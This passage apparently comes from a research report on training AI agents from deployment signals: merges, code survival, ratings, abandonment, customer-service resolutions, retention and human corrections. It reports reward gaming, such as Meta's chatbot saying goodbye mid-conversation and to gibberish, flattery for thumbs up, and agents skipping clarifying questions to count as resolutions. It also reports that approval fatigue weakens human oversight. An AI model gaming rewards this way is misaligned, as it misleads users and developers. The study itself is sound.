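Qi and colleagues ran some of the fixes again to find out which ones worked. They drew 30 rejected fixes whose descriptions reported a measurement, and could run 23 of them. A numerical claim passed if the new measurement showed at least half the claimed improvement, so a fix claimed to double the speed had to make the code at least 1.5 times as fast. Six of the 23 passed. They also ran 30 merged fixes, of which 18 made the code at least 5% faster and reached the claimed number if there was one. Three more made the code faster but by less than claimed, and nine gave no significant gain or made it slower.

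Suppose, for the sake of illustration, that these samples represented all merged and rejected fixes. With 57% of fixes merged, the probability that any given fix works would be:

P(works) = 0.57 × 0.60 + 0.43 × 0.26 ≈ 0.454

Learning that maintainers merged a fix would raise this from 45% to 60%, and learning that they rejected it would lower it to 26%. Bayes' rule gives the probabilities in the other direction, which are the ones that matter for a reward:

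P(merged | works) = (0.57 × 0.60) / 0.454 ≈ 0.75

P(merged | doesn't work) = (0.57 × 0.40) / 0.546 ≈ 0.42

If a merge gives a reward of 1 and a rejection gives 0, a working fix gets about 0.33 more on average than a fix that doesn't work. A learner with enough data could use that difference. But the average reward is 0.51 higher in a repository that nearly always merges agents' work than in one that seldom does (0.84 versus 0.33), so an agent's reward would depend more on the repository than on whether its fix worked.

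One partial remedy is to subtract the repository's usual merge rate from the reward, as GRPO subtracts the group's average. A merge then gets a reward of +0.67 in the repository that seldom merges and +0.16 in the one that usually does. This removes differences caused by how readily repositories merge pull requests, but also any caused by the agent doing better work in some repositories than in others.

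The calculation is only an illustration, because Qi and colleagues chose and tested the two samples differently and warn against comparing them. Every rejected fix in the sample reported a measurement, but only 10 of the 30 merged ones gave a number, so the other 20 only had to be 5% faster. The merged fixes were also ones that the researchers could easily build and run, and they ran each version 12 times at each of three workload sizes. They ran each version of the rejected fixes three times, mostly on a workload that an AI agent had made up. Among the fixes that claimed a specific number, four of the ten merged ones and two of the sixteen rejected ones reached it. This narrower comparison points the same way, but the samples are very small and the other differences remain.

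A fix's quality depends on correctness as well as speed. Fourteen of the 30 merged fixes changed what the program did on inputs that their tests didn't cover, and the descriptions didn't include this change. One changed how a program searched a list of keys, so the search could miss a key if the keys had arrived in descending order. The project's maintainers had to repair it later.

### How long merged code lasts

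People often discover faults like the missed key only when they use the code or build on it, so what happens after the merge might be a better sign of quality than the merge itself. The survival rates from SWE-chat cover code only up to the commit. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tracked about 649,000 lines in 215 repositories, following each line from the merge until a later commit changed or deleted it, or until the end of 2025. For lines still intact then, we know only that they lasted at least that long.

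They compared agents with people by means of a hazard ratio. Take all the lines that nobody has touched since the merge, and ask how quickly people are now changing them. The hazard ratio is this rate for agents' lines divided by the rate for human lines. If people change 10 of every 1,000 untouched human lines in a week and 8 of every 1,000 untouched agent lines, the ratio is 0.8. A ratio below 1 means that agents' code lasts longer, and a ratio above 1 means that people change it sooner. If the ratio stays constant over time, it also connects the shares S(t) of lines that are still intact after time t:

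S_agent(t) = S_human(t)^HR

For example, if 65% of human lines are intact and the hazard ratio is 0.76, we would expect about 72% (0.65^0.76) of the agents' lines to be intact.

Rahman and colleagues found the ratio of 0.76 for Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code taken together. For Devin, the ratio was 0.95, too close to 1 to count as a difference. Both ratios give each pull request equal weight, and the researchers use an invented example to show how much this matters. A repository has 100 pull requests, of which one adds 10,000 lines and the other 99 add 10 lines each. A week later, someone reformats the 10,000 lines and nobody touches the rest. The share of code that people changed is then 91% when measured by lines but 1% when measured by pull requests.

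*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (November 2026), by the same authors, repeats the analysis in 88 defensible ways. It varies, among other things, whether to count lines or blocks of lines, how to follow a line through later commits, whether a renamed variable counts as a change, and whether to compare code across all projects or only within each one. Of these analyses, 44 cover Devin and 44 cover the other four agents, which the paper groups together because a developer supervises them more closely.

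| Agents | How the analysis treats lines | Lasts longer than human code | No significant difference | Changed sooner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, Codex, Cursor, Claude Code | Grouped by repository | 24 | 19 | 1 |
| Copilot, Codex, Cursor, Claude Code | As independent | 42 | 0 | 2 |
| Devin | Grouped by repository | 1 | 40 | 3 |
| Devin | As independent | 16 | 6 | 22 |

Devin's results depend heavily on how the lines are analyzed. Most of its apparent differences in the rows that treat lines as independent disappear when lines are grouped by repository. Grouping accounts for lines that tend to change together. For example, one commit that reformats a file may change a thousand lines, which shouldn't count as a thousand separate pieces of evidence. A single pull request also contains 41.7% of all Devin's lines, and people changed few of them. Leaving it out moved Devin's ratio from 0.90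 to 1.42 in one comparison across projects.

For the four supervised agents, 42 of the 44 estimated ratios are below 1, although 19 of the 44 analyses show no significant difference. Copilot accounts for most of the effect, with a ratio of 0.65 within the same repositories. The lack of a significant difference for Devin is weak evidence that there is none, because only 31 repositories have both Devin's code and human code, and a comparison within them could only have detected a difference of roughly threefold or more.

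For training, the reason people change code matters more than how soon they change it. After correcting for labelling errors, Rahman and colleagues estimate that about one in four later changes repaired a defect, in both agents' code and human code. The rest improved the code, extended it or adapted it to something new. Quick changes can also be planned. When Devin modified its own merged code, it typically did so within three days, and in 14 of the 20 cases the researchers examined, it was continuing the original task or moving on to the next in a series. Rewarding code for staying unchanged would penalize this work and favour code that nobody uses.

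### Reverts, later fixes and incidents

A revert is a more specific sign than an edit that a change was bad, because someone has decided that the project is better off without it, often after seeing it cause trouble. Some reverts have other causes, such as a conflict with another change or a postponed release. The larger problem is that teams can repair a fault with a further change instead of reverting, as the maintainers did with the missed key, which leaves no revert to learn from.

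In a hypothetical set of 1,000 merged changes, 200 contain a serious fault, and the team reverts 16 of these along with 4 sound ones. Of the 20 reverted changes, 80% are faulty, so a revert is strong evidence of a fault. But 184 of the other 980 changes are also faulty. That is 19%, barely below the 20% rate among all merged changes, so under these assumptions the absence of a revert is almost useless as a label.

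Later bug fixes can reveal faults that never lead to a revert, but someone has to decide which commits count as bug fixes. Rahman and colleagues discuss a study by Xia and Miller in which lines written by agents received corrective changes at 1.49 times the rate of lines written by humans. Rahman and colleagues applied a similar design to their own data and found a ratio of 0.68 with labels based mainly on keywords and 1.37 with labels from language models. Neither ratio differed significantly from 1. Keywords can mislabel a commit, for example when a developer writes "fix:" before a change that only tidies code style. People also find commits hard to label. Two human raters agreed with each other about a commit's purpose only about as well as the language models agreed with them.

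Incidents, such as an outage or a leak of customer data, come closest to the harm that a team wants to avoid. They are presumably rarer still, and it can take several harmless-looking changes to cause one. They also depend on where the code runs, since a mistake in the payment system will cause an incident sooner than the same mistake in a script that runs once a year. Rewarding an agent for every month without an incident would therefore mostly reward it for working on unimportant code. A developer could reasonably use confirmed faults to penalize the changes that caused them, and to check whether an agent trained on merges is getting worse.

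## Ratings, abandonment and customer retention

Pull requests exist only in software development. For most other work, an agent's developer has to judge it by how people rate its answers and whether they ask again, leave, come back the next week or cancel. Almost any product can collect these signals, but users often act for reasons that have little to do with how well the agent did.

An *explicit rating* is a judgement the user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs up, a heart or a satisfaction survey response. An *implicit reaction* is something the user does for another purpose that also gives evidence about the model's answer, such as sending a follow-up message, regenerating the answer or continuing the conversation. *Abandonment* means the user stops without indicating whether they got what they needed. *Retention* means a user is still active after a stated time, and *renewal* means a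 customer pays for another period.

| Signal | What it may mean | What else may explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or heart | The answer helped | The user liked the tone, or was saying goodbye |
| Thumbs down | The answer was wrong or useless | The agent was right to refuse, or gave unwelcome news |
| Follow-up message | The agent made a mistake | The user forgot a detail, or has a new task |
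| Regeneration | The first answer was poor | The user wants several versions to choose from |
| Continuing | The conversation is worthwhile | The problem is still there, or the user is arguing |
| Abandonment | The user gave up | The job is done, or the phone rang |
| Retention or renewal | The product is worth having | Switching is a nuisance, or the contract has months to run |

Ratings are scarce. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) cites an estimate that only 1–3% of users give a thumbs up or down. Implicit reactions are more common and sometimes just as clear. In an example from *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), a model that should have answered yes or no adds an explanation, and the user replies, "I said YES or NO only."

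A user's choice to continue a conversation is harder to interpret. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, trained chatbots on several signals from earlier conversations. They found that optimising for conversation length can make replies more controversial or unfriendly, while optimising for positive sentiment or reactions can make them less so. Perhaps people write more when a chatbot annoys them.

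### Meta's experiment with love reactions

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to give it a heart, which Meta calls a love reaction. Only about 0.1% of replies get one. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a model on these reactions.

They first checked whether users who give hearts are more likely to come back. A user counted as retained if they were active between days 8 and 14 after their first day. When the share of first-day replies with a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of retention were 8% higher. Odds are the probability that a user returns divided by the probability that they don't, so raising the odds by 8% would take a 40% retention rate to 41.9%. The odds were 5% higher for the same increase in thumbs up and 7% lower for the same increase in thumbs down.

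This correlation doesn't show that a model that gets more hearts will keep more users. Someone who enjoys talking to an AI will probably give more hearts and come back more often, however good the individual replies are. Hearts also cluster in conversations where people bond with the AI or want help with personal writing, and those people may return more often than someone with a single question. The analysis adjusted for the number of prompts and generated images on the first day, among other things, but it is hard to adjust for how much someone likes chatbots.

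Han and colleagues then trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would get a heart. At the natural rate, only about a thousand of their million training examples would have had hearts, so they raised the share to 10%. A reward model can score any number of replies to the same prompt, which partly makes up for the lack of such comparisons in live use. Meta sampled four replies to each prompt and trained on the one that scored best.

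To test the predictor, the team used it to score replies from ten earlier chatbots to a fixed set of 10,000 prompts. The chatbots' average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in the rate of love reactions when Meta had tested them on users. A standard 95% confidence interval for ten chatbots runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, so the relationship is probably strong. But Meta hadn't optimised any of the ten for love reactions, and the relationship could weaken once a model is trained to maximise the predicted score.

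The main experiment compared three versions of a chatbot. All three weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3, and differed only in the weight on predicted love reactions. Meta assigned users to the versions at random, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on love reactions | Change in love reactions | 95% interval | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
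| 0 | – | – | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | +0.7% to +18.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | +18.7% to +37.4% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat every prompt as independent even though one user may send many. Still, the 28% increase is too large to be due to chance. It mostly reflects a change in manner, as the replies became more cheerful. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The reward model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, so training on it could do little to improve accuracy.

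Han and colleagues report the falls in helpfulness as 4% and 16%. These percentages are hard to interpret because the helpfulness model learned only from differences between replies, so its scale has no natural zero. Under its training formula, if one reply scores *d* higher than another, annotators should prefer it with this probability:

P(prefer the higher-scoring reply) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

The gap of 0.25 between the first and last rows therefore means that annotators would prefer the baseline's reply about 56% of the time. With the weight of 0.1, they would prefer the baseline's reply about 52% of the time. On prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, the rate of safety violations also rose, from 11.4% to 12.8% with the lower weight and 12.7% with the higher one.

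The chatbot learned to say goodbye because users often give hearts as they finish a conversation. In the training data, a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average one to get a heart. With a weight of 0.3, the chatbot said affectionate goodbyes in the middle of conversations, and when one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye in reply after reply. Both versions trained on love reactions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Han and colleagues suggest counting the love score only when the helpfulness score is high, which would still allow a goodbye where the user expects one.

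Even if love reactions did cause retention, these gains would hardly affect it. The stronger setting raised the rate of love reactions by 0.028 percentage points, from 0.1% to 0.128%. If every 10-point increase raised the odds of retention by 8%, this gain would raise them by about 0.02%. A more cheerful chatbot might keep users in other ways, but the published comparison of the three versions measured reactions, not retention.

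### Four biases in users' reactions

Another team at Meta had similar problems with the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict several reactions, including whether the user would continue within ten minutes. In a small study, the predictions of continuing and of a thumbs up agreed well with a reward model trained on annotators' preferences. The team still chose not to optimise for these predictions directly, because of four biases.

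Users often skipped the rating when the chatbot asked a clarifying question, then gave a thumbs up to the final answer. The predictor therefore favoured long answers over questions. An agent fixing the invoice bug might ask which exchange rate to use, and the rating would reward only the last message, even if asking the question made the fix correct. Composer's reward once had the opposite effect and led it to ask too many questions, so the direction of this error depends on the signal.

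Thumbs up also tended to come at the end of a conversation, when people and chatbots thank and compliment each other. A model can exploit this by flattering users, much as Meta's other chatbot did by saying goodbye.

The third bias is that the ratio of positive to negative reactions varied widely between kinds of task, such as romantic role-play and image generation. A predictor can therefore do well by recognising the task and ignoring the quality of the reply. If it has learned little else, it will be bad at choosing among several replies to the same prompt, because they all share the same task. Han and colleagues' reward model may have this weakness too. It scored a reply with a heart above one without 85% of the time, but the two replies came from different conversations, and some conversations attract far more hearts than others.

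Finally, the predictors gave too much weight to the user's mood in earlier turns. A user who is already delighted with a conversation will probably like the next reply, even if it is mediocre.

Nie and colleagues don't report how large any of these biases were, and people chatting for companionship may react differently from people at work. The first and third biases seem likely to matter for agents, because long jobs involve many unrated steps and some kinds of job please people more than others.

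The team also had a warning from its twelfth model. A reward model trained on user conversations scored the new model's replies higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, while one trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. In the live test, engagement among users who engaged at all was 2.9% lower than with the previous model. Annotators' preferences were normally the main part of the reward, so this failure isn't specific to users' reactions. Afterwards, the team used predicted reactions only to help rank candidate replies when selecting training examples. This optimises the signal less strongly, because it can only favour replies that an existing model already writes.

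### Good and bad abandonment

When a user closes the window without comment, the agent may have done the job or failed at it, or the user may have left for an unrelated reason. The same ambiguity arises when people look at a page of search results and click on nothing. Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009) argued in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search* that this is often not the bad sign engineers had long taken it to be, because someone who searches for the weather in New York can read the forecast on the results page. They called this "good abandonment".

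Researchers sampled queries from Google's logs that the user had not followed with a click or another query within 24 hours. They then judged whether an ideal results page could have answered each one. They decided that it could for a currency conversion but not for a search for free ringtones.

| Country | Could have been good abandonment, on phones | Could have been good abandonment, on PCs |
|---|---|---|
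| United States | 54.8% | 31.8% |
| China | 49.8% | 23.3% |
| Japan | 32.3% | 19.0% |

These figures are upper bounds. Li and colleagues looked at the pages Google had returned and judged that they clearly or possibly answered 70% of these queries on phones and 56% on PCs. That makes good abandonment roughly a third of all abandoned queries on phones and a seventh on PCs. The researchers had to guess what each person wanted, because the logs don't show what people needed or whether they found it.

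*Leaving So Soon?* (2012) avoided some of this guesswork by asking searchers why they had left, sometimes as they were leaving. Satisfaction was a common reason, but one in five departures had nothing to do with satisfaction or dissatisfaction. A reward based on departure alone would therefore penalize many good answers or reward many bad ones, depending on whether it counted leaving as a failure or a success.

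Abandonment is easier to interpret with more context. Microsoft's *No Interaction as Indicator of Search Satisfaction* describes how Bing first checked the results page for elements that might contain an answer, and later used the user's behaviour over the whole session. If a user leaves an agent and makes the same request an hour later, that is much stronger evidence of failure than if the user only leaves.

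### When a customer-service case counts as resolved

Some customer-service vendors charge by the solved case, so they have to decide how to count a customer who stops replying. Intercom's AI agent, Fin, answers questions from other companies' customers, and Intercom charges $0.99 for each resolution. Intercom classifies conversations as follows.

| What the customer does | How Intercom counts it |
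|---|---|
| Confirms that Fin's answer helped | Confirmed resolution |
| Leaves after an answer without asking for more help | Assumed resolution |
| Leaves in frustration after an answer | Assumed resolution, unless Fin detects the frustration and brings in a person |
| Doesn't reply to a clarifying question | Abandoned, with no charge |
| Returns to the same conversation for more help | Intercom cancels the resolution |

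An agent trained to maximise this count would have a reason to answer instead of asking a question, since a customer who disappears after an answer counts as a success. Zendesk, a competitor, counts a success only after 72 hours of inactivity, and only if an AI confirms that the reply was relevant. This check would catch an answer to the wrong question but could miss a relevant answer that is false.

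Most resolutions are assumed from the customer's silence. Fergal Reid, Intercom's chief AI officer, said on the podcast Chain of Thought that confirmed resolutions run at about 30–40% of the rate of assumed ones. This means that customers said the answer had helped in only 23 to 29 of every 100 resolutions. Without a correction for the silent customers, the share of these cases that were actually solved could be anywhere from about a quarter to all of them.

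The real figure may be close to the top of that range for some companies. In the forum thread *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (evidueMaker, 2026), a Fin user with about 2,000 conversations a month reported checking them several times. The user typically found only a handful that Fin had recorded as resolved while the customer was still struggling. In most of those, the user thought Fin had answered well and the customer had ignored or disliked the advice. This was one company's informal check, and other contributors pointed out that Intercom doesn't see customers who later phone or send an email elsewhere. Another noted that a customer may leave happy after Fin promises a refund, even if the refund never goes through. A company can at least check its payment records for missing refunds.

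The resolution rate can also rise when the answers stay the same. *Slower Feels Smarter?* (Tabacof, 2025) reports an experiment in which Intercom delayed Fin's replies by 5 to 20 seconds in a random 10% of conversations. The resolution rate rose by up to 2 percentage points. Most of the increase was in assumed resolutions, as one would expect if impatient customers left before reading the answer. But confirmed resolutions also rose by 0.4 points with the longer delays, while satisfaction scores didn't clearly change. Two further experiments gave similar results. Tabacof thinks people may assume that a slower reply took more effort. Whatever the reason, a developer who rewards resolutions will give models some credit just for being slow.

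Intercom still uses resolutions in training, with some precautions. Reid told Chain of Thought that the company trained a model to predict whether an answer would resolve the customer's question, and uses that model's score as part of the reward. Before releasing a new model, Intercom tests it on customers and checks that assumed resolutions rise without confirmed ones falling. Reid worries that the company might otherwise build a "deflection machine", which gets rid of customers without helping them.

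According to VentureBeat, Intercom has since used reinforcement learning based on resolution outcomes to train its own answering model, Apex. Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex* (2026) reports that one large gaming company's resolution rate rose from 68% to 75% when it switched to Apex. Apex is also faster than the model it replaced, but speed doesn't explain the gain, because Tabacof's results suggest that a faster model should have lowered the rate slightly. However, Intercom picked this customer as an example and didn't say how many of the extra resolutions were confirmed. Intercom gives a more informative figure for the next version, Apex 2.0, which it says produces 8.6% more confirmed resolutions than Apex 1.0.

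A vendor that charges per resolution also benefits from defining "resolution" loosely. Intercom's *Resolution Rate vs. Deflection Rate* calls it a conflict of interest when a vendor's own AI decides whether its agent has solved a case. That objection applies at least partly to Intercom, which scores its own agent's conversations.

### Retention and renewal

Retention and renewal are close to what a vendor values, but they also depend on price, competition and the agent's work on many other jobs. Customers decide on renewal only once per contract period, so a customer with an annual contract can be unhappy for eleven months before the decision shows it. An unhappy customer may also stay because switching is hard, and the person who decides may never have used the agent.

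Suppose a customer gives an agent 10,000 jobs in a year. It would renew with a probability of 90% if every job went well and 50% if every job went badly, and each job matters equally. Doing one job well instead of badly then raises the probability of renewal by:

(0.90 − 0.50) / 10,000 = 0.00004

If the developer gave every job a reward of 1 after a renewal and 0 after a cancellation, a good job would receive only 0.00004 more on average than a bad one. In the earlier merged pull request example, the difference between working and faulty fixes was 0.33. If four in five customers renew, the reward has a standard deviation of 0.4, which is far larger than the 0.00004 difference. All 10,000 jobs share the same reward, so if the customer cancels because of a budget cut, every good job that year gets a 0.

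Whether a returning user is a good sign depends on the product. Meta counts a user who comes back in the second week as a success, while Intercom cancels a resolution when a customer comes back to the same conversation. Both choices make sense, because someone who contacts support twice about the same fault probably didn't get it fixed. For an agent that does office work, a return visit is a good sign if the user brings a new task and a bad sign if they bring the old one, so counting return visits isn't enough.

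Han and colleagues warn that very long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to predict from replies than love reactions are. Such signals are more practical for comparing whole models. Nie and colleagues ran seven-day randomised A/B tests of each new model. They measured breadth, the average share of periods in which a user engaged with the product, and depth, the average amount of engagement among users who engaged. Of the eight models they deployed after the public launch, seven improved on the one before, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

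Depth alone can mislead. If 50 people send two messages a week and another 50 send twenty, the average is 11. If a new model then drives away everyone in the first group, the average rises to 20, although nobody is using the product more. Breadth would fall, revealing the loss of users.

Engagement with the characters also grew over the nine months after launch, but Nie and colleagues caution that this growth was "not entirely attributable to model updates". Only the randomised tests separate the effect of a new model from that of other changes, and a week-long test is too short to include many renewals. To measure the effect on annual contracts, a vendor would have to give different customers different models and wait up to a year, and it would probably replace both models before the year was over.

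## Human interruptions, corrections and takeovers

A programmer who stops an agent halfway through a run is reacting to what it is doing at that moment, whereas a renewal decision covers thousands of jobs. In an *interruption*, a person stops the agent before it finishes. A *correction* is a message or edit that shows what the agent should have done. An *approval* is permission for a proposed action or plan. In a *takeover*, a person does some of the steps, then finishes the job or hands it back to the agent.

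If a reviewer rejects a change that took 40 steps, any of those steps may have caused the rejection. An interruption at step 12 marks a specific point in the trajectory, and a correction or takeover also supplies a better action. Some interruptions are very precise even when the user doesn't supply a better action. In an example from Baumann and colleagues, a user asked for an update to a README file (a project's introductory notes), stopped the agent when it began running installation commands, and sent the same request again, word for word.

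### Copying an expert

Learning from corrections comes from imitation learning, in which a model copies an expert's actions. The simplest form, behaviour cloning, trains the model on recordings of the expert doing the whole task. Experts make few mistakes, so the recordings rarely show how to recover from one. When the model makes a mistake, it enters a situation unlike its training examples and becomes more likely to make another. Researchers call this mismatch covariate shift.

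In the worst case, a learner has a small probability ε of going wrong at each step, and after its first error it gets every remaining step wrong. Over T steps, the expected number of wrong steps is roughly:

εT² / 2

A learner that always recovers at once would get only εT steps wrong. With ε = 0.001, a 100-step run has about 5 wrong steps without recovery and 0.1 with it. A 200-step run has about 19 without recovery and 0.2 with it. Doubling the horizon therefore roughly quadruples the number of wrong steps if the learner never recovers, but only doubles it if the learner recovers at once.

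Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. Train a learner on the expert's recordings.
2. Let the learner act, at first perhaps sharing control with the expert.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each state the learner reached.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain, and repeat.

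The learner now gets examples of how to recover from its own mistakes, and the bound on its error grows linearly with the horizon. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, notes that this bound assumes the learner can achieve a low error in the states it visits and guarantees nothing for a finite amount of data. Examples of recovery also help little when the agent can't recover from a mistake, such as deleting the only copy of a database.

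Labelling every step takes a person a lot of effort, and the labels may be poor. In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) point out that a person who steers without controlling the car perceives a lag between turning the wheel and the car's response. In their human-gated version of DAgger, the person watches and takes full control whenever they see fit. It did better than DAgger and behaviour cloning in driving tests. A programmer supervising a coding agent works in much the same way.

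The drawback is that someone has to keep watching. In robot-gated methods, the learner asks for help instead. ThriftyDAgger, one such method, asks when several versions of its policy disagree or when it estimates that it is unlikely to finish the task. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the coding agent Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and that on complex tasks it stops to ask more often than people interrupt it.

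### DAgger for language-model agents

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to fixing software bugs, with a larger coding model as the teacher. At each turn, a random draw determined whether the teacher or the student acted, and the teacher acted less often as training went on. Whichever acted, the student trained to reproduce the action the teacher chose for that turn. The table shows the share of 466 SWE-bench Verified tasks that each of two students, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, solved after different kinds of training.

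| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| GRPO, with test results as the reward | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Copying the teacher's successful runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| Matching the teacher's token probabilities on the student's own runs | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger, with control changing turn by turn | 27.3% | 29.8% |

DAgger's lead over the best method without shared control is 3.9 points for the smaller student and 3.6 for the larger, or about 17 or 18 tasks. If the results were independent, the margin of error on each difference would be about 5.6 points, so neither is conclusive alone. But DAgger led for both students, and the training also had the effect expected from theory. As the student copied more of the teacher's runs, its choices in the states it reached by itself began to drift from the teacher's, whereas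 with DAgger they stayed close. The GRPO result is a weak test of reinforcement learning because that training used only 293 tasks.

A takeover in real work usually comes partway through a run. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) simulated this by having a student model start each task and an expert model take over at a random turn. They kept only the runs that passed the tests. A 32-billion-parameter student trained on 961 of these runs plus 961 full expert runs solved 23 more tasks out of 500 than one trained on 2,000 full expert runs.

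The student trained only on the expert's part of each run and solved 40.0% of the tasks. When the training data also included the steps before the takeover, it solved 31.8%, barely more than the 31.2% it had solved before this training. A smaller student did equally well with or without those steps. Still, a developer with a log of takeovers should be wary of training on the agent's own steps, even if the job ended well.

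An expert who takes over doesn't need to finish the task. In *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026), three teacher steps on command-line tasks gave a score 7.8 points higher than one step did, for 11% more spending on the teacher. Letting the teacher finish gave no clear further gain. The last steps of a long takeover can even do harm. On a question-answering task where the teacher continued only failed runs, dropping everything after its third step raised accuracy by 0.34 points. The researchers suspect that when a takeover runs long, the teacher was often struggling too.

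In all three studies, the expert was a model the researchers could call on at any step, and most handovers happened at random. The results are good evidence that expert actions are valuable in states the agent reached itself, but they don't establish how much an agent would learn from the few moments when a busy person chooses to step in.

### One takeover as three kinds of training data

Suppose the agent is fixing the invoice bug and, at step 12, starts rewriting a rounding function that the tax report also uses. The programmer stops it, adds a line that converts each amount to the invoice's currency before the total is calculated, and runs the tests. Before training, the agent has a 60% chance of rewriting the function at this step, a 10% chance of converting the amounts, and a 30% chance of writing a fixed exchange rate into the code, which would be worse.

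A developer can use this takeover in three ways:

- **As a penalty.** The rewrite gets a reward of −1, and training makes it less probable.
- **As a demonstration.** The agent trains to reproduce what the programmer did from step 12 on. The objective for that step is to raise log π(a⁺ | s), where *s* is the situation and *a⁺* is the programmer's action.
- **As a preference.** Training raises the probability of the programmer's action relative to the agent's action, *a⁻*. One simple objective is to maximise the logarithm of π(a⁺ | s) / [π(a⁺ | s) + π(a⁻ | s)].

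The table shows the effect of one update in a toy model with one adjustable score per action and a learning rate of 1.

| Action at step 12 | Before | After penalty | After demonstration | After preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the rounding function | 60% | 44% | 41% | 32% |
| Convert each amount first | 10% | 12% | 31% | 30% |
| Write in a fixed exchange rate | 30% | 44% | 28% | 38% |

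The penalty makes the rewrite less likely, but most of the lost probability goes to the fixed exchange rate, because the agent already favoured it over the right answer. The demonstration directly makes the right action more likely. The preference separates the two actions it compares more than the other signals do, but it contains no information about the third, which also becomes more likely. Real preference methods usually add a term that keeps the model close to its earlier version.

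A log of interruptions contains only negative feedback, and penalties are more informative when the agent also gets positive feedback. Suhr and Artzi (2023) had users give an agent both kinds in real time as it followed their instructions, and turned the feedback into immediate rewards. Over thousands of interactions, the agent's accuracy rose by 15.4 percentage points, and the feedback was roughly as useful as demonstrations.

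A model can learn too broad a lesson from demonstrations. *Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) studied small models that asked needless questions, such as which draft to send to Sam when there was only one. A rule-based program stood in for the human supervisor and supplied the correct action. In all three repetitions, training one model to copy these corrections damaged behaviour it should have kept. But in three of the other four model families, copying worked better than the more targeted edit the researchers had designed. If every correction in the data replaces a question with an action, a developer should probably include cases where asking was right.

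To form a preference between whole continuations, the developer would need to know what the agent would have done after step 12. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, address this by predicting the next few states as if the agent had kept repeating its action, and assuming that the person would have made the same correction in each. Predicting further ahead covers more of the dangerous states but makes the labels less reliable. For example, converting the amounts might still be the right advice one step into the rewrite, but ten steps later the agent would first have to undo its changes.

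A developer can also combine these uses. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), the robot-training method HIL-SERL stores people's corrective actions with both its demonstrations and the robot's own experience.

### What an intervention leaves out

The step where someone intervenes may not be the one where the agent went wrong. The agent could have misread the currency module at step 4, and the rewrite at step 12 would then be a sensible response to that mistake. In that case, penalizing step 12 would not correct the misreading.

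The agent may also have done nothing wrong. Anthropic used Claude to sort 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code by their cause. The most common reasons were:

| Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to do the next step, such as testing | 7% |
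| The requirements had changed | 5% |

The last three rows make up 19% of interruptions, and penalizing the agent would be a mistake in nearly all of those cases. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) found a similar mixture for web agents, with people stepping in to correct errors, refine their preferences or help with part of the task.

A correction's scope can also be unclear. The programmer may want amounts converted first in every invoice or only in this one. *TellOnce* (2026) describes a system that turns corrections into lasting rules. Each rule has a stated scope that the system can revise, but ambiguous corrections remain hard to interpret.

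A user's silence or approval is weaker evidence that an agent acted well than it looks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. In a test with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers blocked it. The blocking rate was about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more requests.

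Even if the testers had approved every safe command, an approval would have multiplied the odds that a command was safe by only 1 / 0.864, or 1.16. After 50 requests, the factor would be about 1.05. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than real users, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing these requests with an automated check. But *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) also says that users of products like Cursor stop reading carefully after enough requests. Approval of a plan is probably more informative, since Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see.

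People also supervise differently as they gain experience. Anthropic found that users with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. The rate in SWE-chat was 4.5%. The share of sessions in which users auto-approved every action also rose over the same range of experience, from about 20% to over 40%. New users tend to check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when they see a problem. A developer who counted interruptions as failures would therefore record almost twice as many failures per turn for the same model with experienced users.

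How people work with an agent also depends on how well they know the task. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a typical prompt from a novice led to about 5 actions by the agent, compared with 12 for an expert. When a session ran into trouble, 19% of novices abandoned it without having produced any code, compared with 5–7% of everyone else. Corrections will therefore come disproportionately from people who know what to ask for, and a model trained on them may learn little about helping the people who give up.

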